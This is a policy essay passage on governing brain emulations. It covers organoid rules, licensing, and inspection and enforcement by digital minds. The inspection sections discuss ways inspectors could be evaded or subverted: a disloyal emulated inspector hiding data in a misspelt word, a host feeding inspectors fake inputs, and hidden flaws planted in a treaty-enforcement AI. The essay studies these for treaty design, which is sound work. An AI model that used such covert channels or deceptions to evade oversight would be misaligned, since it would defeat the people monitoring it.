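Monitoring falls mostly to governments. The 2024 draft asked each state to monitor and evaluate its own policies and to put a national body in charge of oversight. UNESCO would provide methods for assessing a country's readiness and a technology's possible effects, along with an observatory to collect research and examples of good practice. After the adoption, Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics* reported that UNESCO still planned to offer both kinds of assessment, as well as training. UNESCO's constitution also requires members to report on what they have done about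 its recommendations. These arrangements help willing governments improve, but they give foreign inspectors no right to enter laboratories and impose no fines on governments that do nothing.

The recommendation may still lead to binding law. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, points out that the EU's AI Act drew at least partly on UNESCO's earlier recommendation on AI. But the United States, the country that matters most, may be hard to influence this way. It accounts for 47 percent of the neurotechnology patent applications that Radu cites, and in July 2025 it announced that it would leave UNESCO at the end of 2026.

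### Brain organoids

Brain organoids raise the question of moral status more directly, because scientists are trying to make them more like brains. Researchers grow organoids from stem cells to study how the brain develops and what goes wrong in disease. A typical one is about the size of a lentil and contains several million cells. Researchers can fuse several together, transplant them into animals or connect them to computers.

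In May 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, reported on how to govern this work. *Neural organoids* found that no British law or regulator covers the organoids themselves. The Human Tissue Act 2004 governs cells that come from a person's body but excludes material created outside it. A hospital therefore needs consent to take a patient's cells for research, but the legal controls no longer apply once a laboratory has turned those cells into organoids.

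The same gap would probably exist for emulations. Under the act, a British institute would need a licence and proper consent to store a dead volunteer's brain for research. The regulator would have no authority over electron microscope images of the brain, because they contain no cells.

The Nuffield Council decided not to call for a law now. It considers organoids models of brain tissue, not brains, and sees no sign yet that they are complex enough to feel anything. It prefers guidance that scientists, regulators, funders, tissue banks and journal editors would write together. The guidance would list features that may indicate sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain. A project whose organoids had one of these features would get closer ethical scrutiny but wouldn't have to stop.

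That approach suits organoids, which start out very simple. A faithful human emulation would have almost every brain-like feature on such a list from the start, so it would automatically receive closer scrutiny. Reviewers would still have to decide whether software can feel at all.

In April 2025, China's national science ethics committee issued the first guidelines specifically for organoids. They call for specialised review committees and several methods of monitoring for emerging consciousness, including measurements of electrical activity, but the Nuffield Council notes that they set no numerical thresholds. The guidelines also ask researchers to seek fresh consent from donors when the work takes an unexpected turn. Such a rule would be valuable if someone later wanted to emulate brains donated to dementia research, but those donors would be dead and unable to consent again.

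Scientists have also sought international guidance on organoid research. In November 2025 Sergiu Pașca, who grows organoids at Stanford, and the law professor Hank Greely organised a meeting at Asilomar in California. The Scientist's *As Neural Organoid Research Accelerates, Scientists Discuss Ethics* reports that participants debated what donors' broad consent should cover. That month Pașca and other researchers, ethicists and lawyers called in the journal Science for a "continuing international process to watch, and to guide" the field. Their proposal covers monitoring, shared guidance and public consultation, but no treaty backs it, so it would depend on laboratories cooperating voluntarily.

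Progress in Britain has also been modest. By July 2026 the British groups were in early discussions about the guidance, according to the British Neuroscience Association's *BNA helps shape national best practice for neural organoid research* (2026). The Nuffield Council also wants a central record of projects, but concedes that without legislation there is no obvious organisation to run it and no way to make anyone contribute.

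### Two appeals in November 2026

Recent statements on AI are broader but no firmer. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

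Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026).

An agreement to test AI systems and report incidents could cover emulations if its parties counted them as AI systems. It would help most with the dangers that emulations pose to others, such as a group of copies breaking into other people's computers. It would do less to protect the emulations themselves, because even the suffering of a thousand copies in a data centre might never count as an incident.

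Companies themselves signed the Paris Call, but not the cloning declaration or UNESCO's recommendation. Private firms may build the first emulations, so their promises would matter. But a firm that intends to mistreat emulations can decline to sign.

### What the rules that held had behind them

The table puts the same questions to each set of rules.

| Rules | What they ask | Whom they bind | Who checks | What follows a breach | Would they reach an emulation? |
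|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN declaration on cloning, 2005 | Prohibit cloning that is incompatible with human dignity | Nobody | Nobody | Nothing | Almost certainly not |
| China's rules on embryo editing in 2018 | No edited embryos in pregnancies | Clinics and researchers in China | Local ethics committees and health officials | No specific criminal penalty | No |
| China's criminal law since 2021 | No implanting of edited or cloned embryos | Anyone in China | Police and courts | Up to seven years in prison | No |
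| UNESCO's recommendation, 2025 | Consent and security for neural data | Nobody, unless states pass laws | Each government, which reports on itself | Nothing, unless national law provides for it | The scan, but the emulation only as data |
| British rules that affect organoids | Consent and licences for donated tissue | Tissue banks and researchers | A regulator, for the tissue only | Possible prosecution for misusing tissue | Only the brain before the scan |
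| Paris Call, 2026 | Outside testing and incident alerts | Nobody legally; 16 signatories made promises | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Probably only criticism | Perhaps, if it counts as AI |

Only two of these norms, those against cloning babies and editing their genes, are old enough to show whether they hold. Nobody is known to have cloned a human baby. One scientist is known to have edited babies' genes, and he went to prison. In both cases, most governments and scientists condemned one clearly defined act. Committing it required a clinic with licensed staff, and national courts could imprison offenders. The international texts added little, which fits the finding by Hoffman's team that most treaties outside trade and finance had weak effects.

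Two cases are not much evidence, and cloning or editing a child was medically risky and something almost nobody needed. The gain *G* in the earlier condition for deterrence was therefore small, so even a modest chance of punishment could be enough. A company might expect to earn a great deal from unprotected emulations if they worked better or more cheaply than AI, and the same measures would then have to overcome a much stronger motive.

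Some of these controls barely apply to private work. Journals can refuse to publish unethical research, which matters to scientists who want recognition, but a company can do without journals. Eon released its fly emulation in a video, with no journal paper. Funders can attach conditions to their grants, but those conditions don't cover privately funded work. The Nuffield Council reports that in the United States, federal rules restrict organoid research that uses federal money, while private money and permissive state laws allow a wider range of experiments. It also warns that more organoid research is moving into companies, which may have no established ethics review. Emulation research could also move into companies. Flourish already has $500 million for its brain research, more than the estimated cost of emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons.

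The Nuffield Council recommends that British tissue banks refuse foreign requests for tissue if the intended use would be illegal or unethical in Britain. A similar refusal could delay a company's scan of a human brain, but the company could recruit its own volunteers or make an arrangement with an organisation that stores people in the hope of reviving them.

Medical licensing is the strongest existing means of enforcement. To scan a dying volunteer, a company would probably need doctors to preserve the brain, who could lose their licences or be prosecuted, as He Jiankui was. Hacking laws could also apply to someone who stole the finished scan. Both would apply to private companies as much as to universities.

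Nearly all of these controls fail to reach the company in country C that runs the surgeon's copies. It bought the scan from an intruder, so it has never asked a tissue bank for a brain or a doctor for help. It has no grant to lose and doesn't want to publish. Its owners would have reason to worry only if C made their work a crime and its police were willing to search the data centre.

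## Designs that could make an agreement hold

Country C is unlikely to pass such a law unprompted, so other states would have to detect the surgeon's copies from outside the country and make them expensive to run. Proposed designs range from a licence, which a government could introduce now, to inspectors that are themselves emulations.

### Licences for scanning brains and running emulations

Chomanski favours a licensing system over either a ban or no restrictions. A public body would vet people who want to make emulations, monitor those it approves and punish any who abuse their power. Without restrictions, corrupt people could gain complete power over emulations, while a ban would give up the benefits of emulation and might create a black market.

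Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, suggests what the conditions of a licence might be. A "sentience candidate" is a system for which the evidence of sentience is too strong to ignore responsibly, and detailed enough to help people design precautions. Any company trying to create an artificial candidate, or running even a small risk of doing so, would need a licence. To get one, it would sign up to a code of practice. Birch tentatively suggests that the code should require:

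- a written case for the work, which an independent panel would assess
- immediate publication of any behaviour that scientists treat as a sign of sentience in animals
- disclosure of how many possibly sentient systems the company is making, and of what type.

Emulation fits this scheme better than most AI does. Birch concedes that nobody can say which AI research risks creating sentience, so a rule may cover far too much of the field or an odd selection of it. But he sees a clear case for treating a neuron-by-neuron emulation of any sentience candidate as a candidate too. His list of candidates includes adult insects, so a company emulating a fly would need a licence. He lists nematode worms only as a priority for investigation, so a worm emulation would be a borderline case.

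Companies would resist the disclosure rules. Birch points to British animal research, where scientists have to justify their work to a panel whose members must keep the details confidential. The same arrangement could protect a company's trade secrets without letting it work entirely in secret.

Capture of the licensing body is a more serious danger. Chomanski borrows this objection from the philosopher Christopher Freiman, who opposes licences for parents because politics often shapes such decisions more than evidence does. If making emulations brings money or prestige, companies will want to control the licensing body. Suppose three firms can scan a human brain, and most of the licensing panel used to work for them. The panel could approve all three and reject newcomers on welfare grounds, which would protect the firms from competition without benefiting the emulations.

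Expert panels that review emulation research are likely to be captured by the people they oversee, because the field is small. If fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, almost every qualified expert will be an applicant's colleague, rival or former student. Birch would have panels of ordinary citizens debate which precautions are proportionate. These panels would be harder to capture, though they would still depend on the same experts for their facts. An international agreement could also give each national panel a member from a rival country, who would have little reason to favour local firms.

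### Protection that emulations buy for themselves

Chomanski is more hopeful about competition than about a single regulator. Adapting a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, he considers one being vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish, it can get that thing only from the other, and the other is free to refuse. An emulation that can run only on its maker's computer meets all three conditions. It would be less vulnerable if it could rent computing time from ten independent companies.

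Protection could work the same way. Emulations would spend part of their wages on a protection agency and could switch to another if it served them badly. Each agency would watch for its rivals' neglected clients, who might become its customers. Emulations could also choose their citizenship, so governments would compete for their taxes by treating them well. If an emulation is the same person as the original, the volunteer could sign with an agency before the scan. The retired surgeon's agency would then have had a commercial reason to search for stolen copies of her.

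The scheme depends on emulations having money to spare. In the unregulated market that Shulman describes, wages fall until they barely cover the rent of a computer. An emulation that earned $40.50 an hour and paid $40 for its hardware would have 50 cents left for everything else, including protection. Emulations that had severe brain damage or that a laboratory kept for pain research would earn nothing. A tax on emulation companies could pay for the emulations' protection, but the agency's customer would then be the government, which the agency would have less reason to offend.

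An emulation also can't hire anyone if its owner controls its only connection to the outside world. Agencies might look for isolated emulations, but an owner could turn them away unless the law required him to let them in. A licence could require every human emulation to have a regular private call with an agency of its choice, so that a missed call would be a warning. This would not help emulations in unlicensed laboratories.

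Free choice of citizenship gives no protection to emulations in a hostile state that won't let them leave. Even a state that appears to agree may not release them, because an emulation emigrates by sending a copy of its file, and the state could keep running the original. The emigrant would be safe abroad but might never learn that another version of it had been kept behind.

Competition would most help emulations that have savings, can speak freely and live under working courts. Emulated animals have none of these advantages, so Chomanski would let outsiders sue on their behalf for a share of the damages. To limit the temptation to let abuse continue, he suggests that makers of emulations might buy liability insurance.

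Insurance could also pay for inspections. Suppose a laboratory runs 500 emulated mice and would owe $10,000 for each one it abused, or $5 million in total. If an insurer put the chance of losing such a case at 5 percent a year, it would charge at least $250,000 a year. If regular inspections reduced the chance to 1 percent, the premium could fall to $50,000, and the laboratory would save money as long as the inspections cost less than $200,000 a year. But a court would first have to accept that an emulated mouse can be harmed. Chomanski also worries about a "race to the bottom", in which countries narrow their definitions of abuse to attract research, and says he isn't sure how to prevent it. Common minimum standards would help, but states would have to agree on them.

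### Inspection teams made of copies

For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left, according to Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026), in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* They went home remembering what they had seen. Shulman proposes inspectors who wouldn't. He imagines two mutually distrustful states, each governed by copies of its own trusted emulations, that enforce a treaty through joint teams. The protocol would work as follows:

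1. Each state chooses an emulation whose loyalty it has tested, saves its state and contributes copies to the team.
2. The team runs inside a program that protects its members from tampering. The program is open source, so every party can examine it.
3. The team enters a party's territory and receives signals from cameras and other sensors. All its members can check these signals.
4. The members observe and test the people there for breaches of the treaty.
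5. Each member has a separate alarm, so the others can't stop it from reporting a breach.
6. Messages to the outside are public and short, which leaves little room for a hidden code.
7. The parties regularly return the team to its saved state, for example after each inspection, so that its members forget what they learned about the country's defences.

Using inspectors who remember nothing afterwards would ease the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. For example, generals who refused to show human inspectors more than 40 percent of their data centres might show these inspectors 60 percent.

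An agreement that limits inspectors to short reports would need to define "short" precisely. Eleven freely chosen letters can carry 49 bits of information, enough to identify any square metre on Earth, so a disloyal inspector could hide a missile's location in what looked like a misspelt word. A fixed list of answers would be safer. Cankaya's working paper on AI agreements, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes an AI auditor that reads private files and can reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each reply carries at most two bits, so leaking the same location would take at least 25 inspections.

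An emulated inspection team perceives only the input its computer supplies, so a host that controlled the hardware could show the team a fake data centre with no violations, much as OpenMind let Emma believe she had escaped. A host that stole the team's saved state could test the deception on copies of the team until it worked.

Resetting the team also erases what it has learned. The inspectors at Votkinsk had years to learn what a normal truck looked like, but a reset team could fall for the same trick every time. Hanson raises this objection to short-lived copies of one saved state in *Shulman On Superorgs*, and it applies to inspectors as much as to workers. The parties could train a new saved state on lessons they had both approved, but to choose those lessons they would have to discuss what earlier teams had seen.

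Past treaties offer some guidance on who should serve on an inspection team. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026) examined 99 verification mechanisms in 31 arms control agreements. In agreements between two states, the parties inspected each other under 58 of 61 mechanisms. Institutions such as treaty bodies ran only 21 percent of all the mechanisms, but they carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections, which usually follow a suspicion of cheating. The sample is small, but it suggests that a treaty with many members should add inspectors who belong to none of the parties.

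### Inspectors that forget and the privacy of a mind

Bostrom and Shulman suggest a simpler inspector, a single digital mind with full access to a private computer. It would report whether a crime was taking place on the computer, then discard its memories of the inspection. Its source code could be public. They want inspection to cover private citizens as well as governments, because someone could create, imprison or torture a digital mind entirely on a home computer. They compare the service this would require to child protection.

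Suppose such an inspector visits the surgeon's lawful emulation in country A. To find out whether anyone has altered her, it may have to read her memories. Forgetting them afterwards prevents gossip and blackmail, but the inspector has still read them. Bostrom and Shulman themselves think an AI could conceivably violate someone's privacy "merely by thinking", if it worked out their inner thoughts from public behaviour. Reading them directly is surely a greater intrusion.

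An abusive owner could edit an emulation until it refused inspection, so inspections should not depend entirely on the emulation's consent. A reasonable compromise would be for inspectors to examine access logs and settings routinely, but read memories only if the emulation asked or the logs showed tampering. This would miss some abuse, but routinely reading memories would subject every emulation to the kind of surveillance that Bradley and Saad count among the wrongs done to Emma.

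Some checks don't require a digital mind. According to Lawfare, one party can run an agreed program on its private data and prove the result to another without revealing the data. A laboratory might use this method to prove that its mice's pain circuits were off. The method is still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one processor to prove a single step of a mid-sized language model, and many brain models take thousands of steps for every second they simulate.

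Inspectors could instead check at random times. As Cankaya points out, a state that wants to cheat without openly leaving a treaty has to avoid detection every time. If each forbidden run has a 1 percent chance of being detected, a laboratory that does 300 runs has about a 95 percent chance of being caught (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

### Treaty bots and hidden flaws

Finding a breach is of little use if nobody acts on it. Bostrom and Shulman propose a treaty bot, an AI that the parties would build to enforce their agreement. The British and American governments kept quiet about the Soviet biological weapons programme to protect other negotiations. A treaty bot would have no such conflict, so *r*, the chance that a sanction follows detection, could approach 1. That would be dangerous if the evidence were poor, because a bot that acted on every alarm from the remote test described earlier would mostly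 punish the innocent.

Treaty bots could also apply rules that depend on judgment, but a government that thinks software feels nothing would want a bot that applied the rules on that assumption. Bostrom and Shulman expect AI to be more helpful in enforcing agreements than in reaching them.

For many purposes the bot would have to be at least as intelligent as a person, and each party would need to know that the other hadn't hidden a flaw in it. Bostrom and Shulman consider two ways to build that trust:

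| Method | Why it might work | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The parties build the bot together and make it understandable to both | Each can examine every part | The more skilled party plants a flaw too subtle for the other to find |
| The less skilled party builds the bot and the more skilled party inspects it | The party best able to hide a flaw doesn't write the program | The less skilled party can't build a bot good enough for the job |

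Arms control experts have a similar problem with devices that check nuclear warheads. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) explain that the host must be sure the device can't reveal secrets, and the inspector must be sure its readings are genuine. American working groups took up the problem in 1999 and 2000, and *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* describes satisfying both sides as a continuing challenge. According to Cankaya, three decades of work have produced only extremely simple chips that both sides trust. One reason is that an attacker can sabotage a chip without adding any circuits, by changing the impurities in its silicon, and even an electron microscope will rarely reveal the change.

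*Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser, 2018) describes a way to guard against sabotaged chips in warhead inspections. It uses a radiation detector built around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s. The processor's designers had no reason to sabotage it, because they never imagined that anyone would use it to inspect warheads. The detector keeps sensitive data on punched cards. But a 6502 has only a few thousand transistors and could never run a human-level mind, which would need modern chips with billions.

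Cankaya therefore recommends that each party, and preferably a neutral third, examine the same data on its own isolated computer, instead of both sides trusting a single machine. The system would release a verdict only if the results matched, so a flaw hidden in one computer would show up as a mismatch. This would work better for inspection than for enforcement, because a party that expected an unfavorable verdict could block it by making its own computer produce a different result. The parties would need to agree in advance on how to tell a malfunction from cheating.

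### Making the inspectors

Shulman's teams and Bostrom and Shulman's treaty bots would enforce agreements, but someone would have to create these trustworthy digital minds before there were enforceable rules on how to treat them. To obtain a loyal emulation, the governments in Shulman's proposal would put copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observing their software directly. They could also experiment on copies and delete the failures. A research ethics treaty would restrict many of these practices, so the first digital inspectors would probably come from uninspected laboratories.

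Emulated inspectors would also arrive too late to watch the first human scan. AI inspectors could be ready sooner, but Bostrom and Shulman think it isn't obvious whether present or near-term AI systems are conscious, so using them may only move the ethical problem from emulations to AIs.

Human inspectors and ordinary software could check compliance without requiring a new digital mind. If states later wanted emulated inspectors, they could begin with a short agreement on how to treat them, covering consent, editing and what happens when they retire. Each government would want the other to treat its own emulated inspectors well, giving the two a common interest that they may lack in the treatment of emulated mice.

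### When enforcement becomes tyranny

An enforcer that no state could resist might be worse than the breaches it was meant to stop. Shulman observes that a government could station one loyal copy of an emulation beside every resident, either to uphold a democratic constitution or to create "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Today's dictators depend on soldiers and officials who may change sides. Bostrom and Shulman warn that a despot with digital minds as enforcers would be harder to overthrow and would have less need to accommodate anyone else's interests.

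They also expect governments to find it easier to build enforcement bots for domestic use than for use between rivals, because at home a government can rely on staff it already trusts. Governments could therefore gain tools for domestic oppression before they have tools for enforcing a treaty. Their proposed safeguard is to put AI security forces under the joint control of several groups in society.

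A treaty could apply the same principle by separating the power to warn from the power to punish. Suppose five parties each have one member on an enforcement body, and each member has an independent 10 percent chance of coming under the control of someone who wants to misuse it. If any member could impose sanctions alone, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one could abuse that power. If sanctions required three members to agree, the chance that corrupt members could impose them on their own would fall to 0.9 percent. Any single member could still raise an alarm. But three honest members might fail to agree about a real breach, which would lower *r*.

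For the same reason, giving any enforcer permanent powers at the start would be unwise. Bostrom and Shulman advise against early choices that could remove the will to reverse them. If the parties had to renew the inspectors' mandate every five years, they could correct mistakes more easily, but a state could also threaten to let the mandate lapse.

### An agreement in stages

States don't have to wait for treaty bots, because the four stages in the table use people, laws and supply chains that already exist. The third column refers to the four premises of the case for pessimism: disagreement between states (1), the gain from cheating (2), secrecy (3) and weak enforcement (4).

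| Stage | What the parties would do | Premise it weakens | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reporting | Declare large brain scans and let the other parties visit | 3, and 1 in part | Stolen scans and small animals |
| 2. Funding and publication | Require registration and ethics review | 1, and 2 for scientists who want recognition | Private companies that don't publish |
| 3. Whistleblowers | Protect and reward people who report breaches | 3 | Projects with very few staff |
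| 4. Trade | Refuse equipment and business to violators | 2 and 4 | States that make everything they need |

A reporting rule should depend on what a laboratory produces, because better microscopes would soon make a limit on equipment obsolete. It might apply to any scan that shows the synapses in more than one cubic centimetre of human brain. That is a thousand times the largest such sample mapped so far, but less than a thousandth of a whole brain, so other states would hear about a project long before anyone could run an emulation from its scans. Governments could accept the rule without agreeing that emulations can suffer, because each would have its own security reasons to want the reports.

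Conditions on funding and publication could give emulations some protection. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) recommends that organisations generally pause their work if they come to believe they have accidentally built a conscious system. Funders could make this a condition of their grants. *Informed Consent for AI Consciousness Research* (2026) gives ethics committees a three-tier assessment based on observable signs, with protection increasing as evidence accumulates. A committee could then require virtual painkillers for an emulated mouse without first deciding whether it is conscious. Journals could refuse results from unregistered scans, as they do with unregistered medical trials.

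Whistleblowers matter most once a scan is finished, because there is no longer a large facility to detect. States could make it unlawful to sue or dismiss employees who report a breach, and offer residence to those who must flee. They could also pay rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties when these exceed $1 million. If protected employees tripled the chance of discovering the laboratory that ran a stolen copy for a year, from 10 to 30 percent, the penalty needed to outweigh its gain of 10 would fall from 250 to about 83.

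Trade measures would reduce the gain as well. If 80 percent of the customers of the company in country C were in member states and stopped buying, its gain would fall from 10 to 2, and the necessary penalty from 83 to about 17. These numbers are invented, but the effects multiply, so several weak measures could together deter a breach that none would deter alone. However, customers may be unable to tell whether an emulation or an AI did their work. Only a few companies make advanced chips and electron microscopes, so controls on those would be easier to apply.

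The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, is an encouraging precedent. It restricts trade in controlled chemicals with countries that haven't joined, and every country has now joined. Affordable substitutes for those chemicals also helped, and cheap AI might help an agreement on brain emulation in the same way.

Trade measures could fail if the leading states used them only against others. *Who watches the watchers*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that systems don't last if they burden weak states and exempt strong ones. Its example is India, which rejected the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, built the bomb and gained standing. The countries with the most advanced emulation laboratories would therefore have to open them to inspection first, and share medical results with members that had none. Otherwise, a country without such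 a laboratory could reasonably conclude that it would gain more respect by building one than by joining the agreement.
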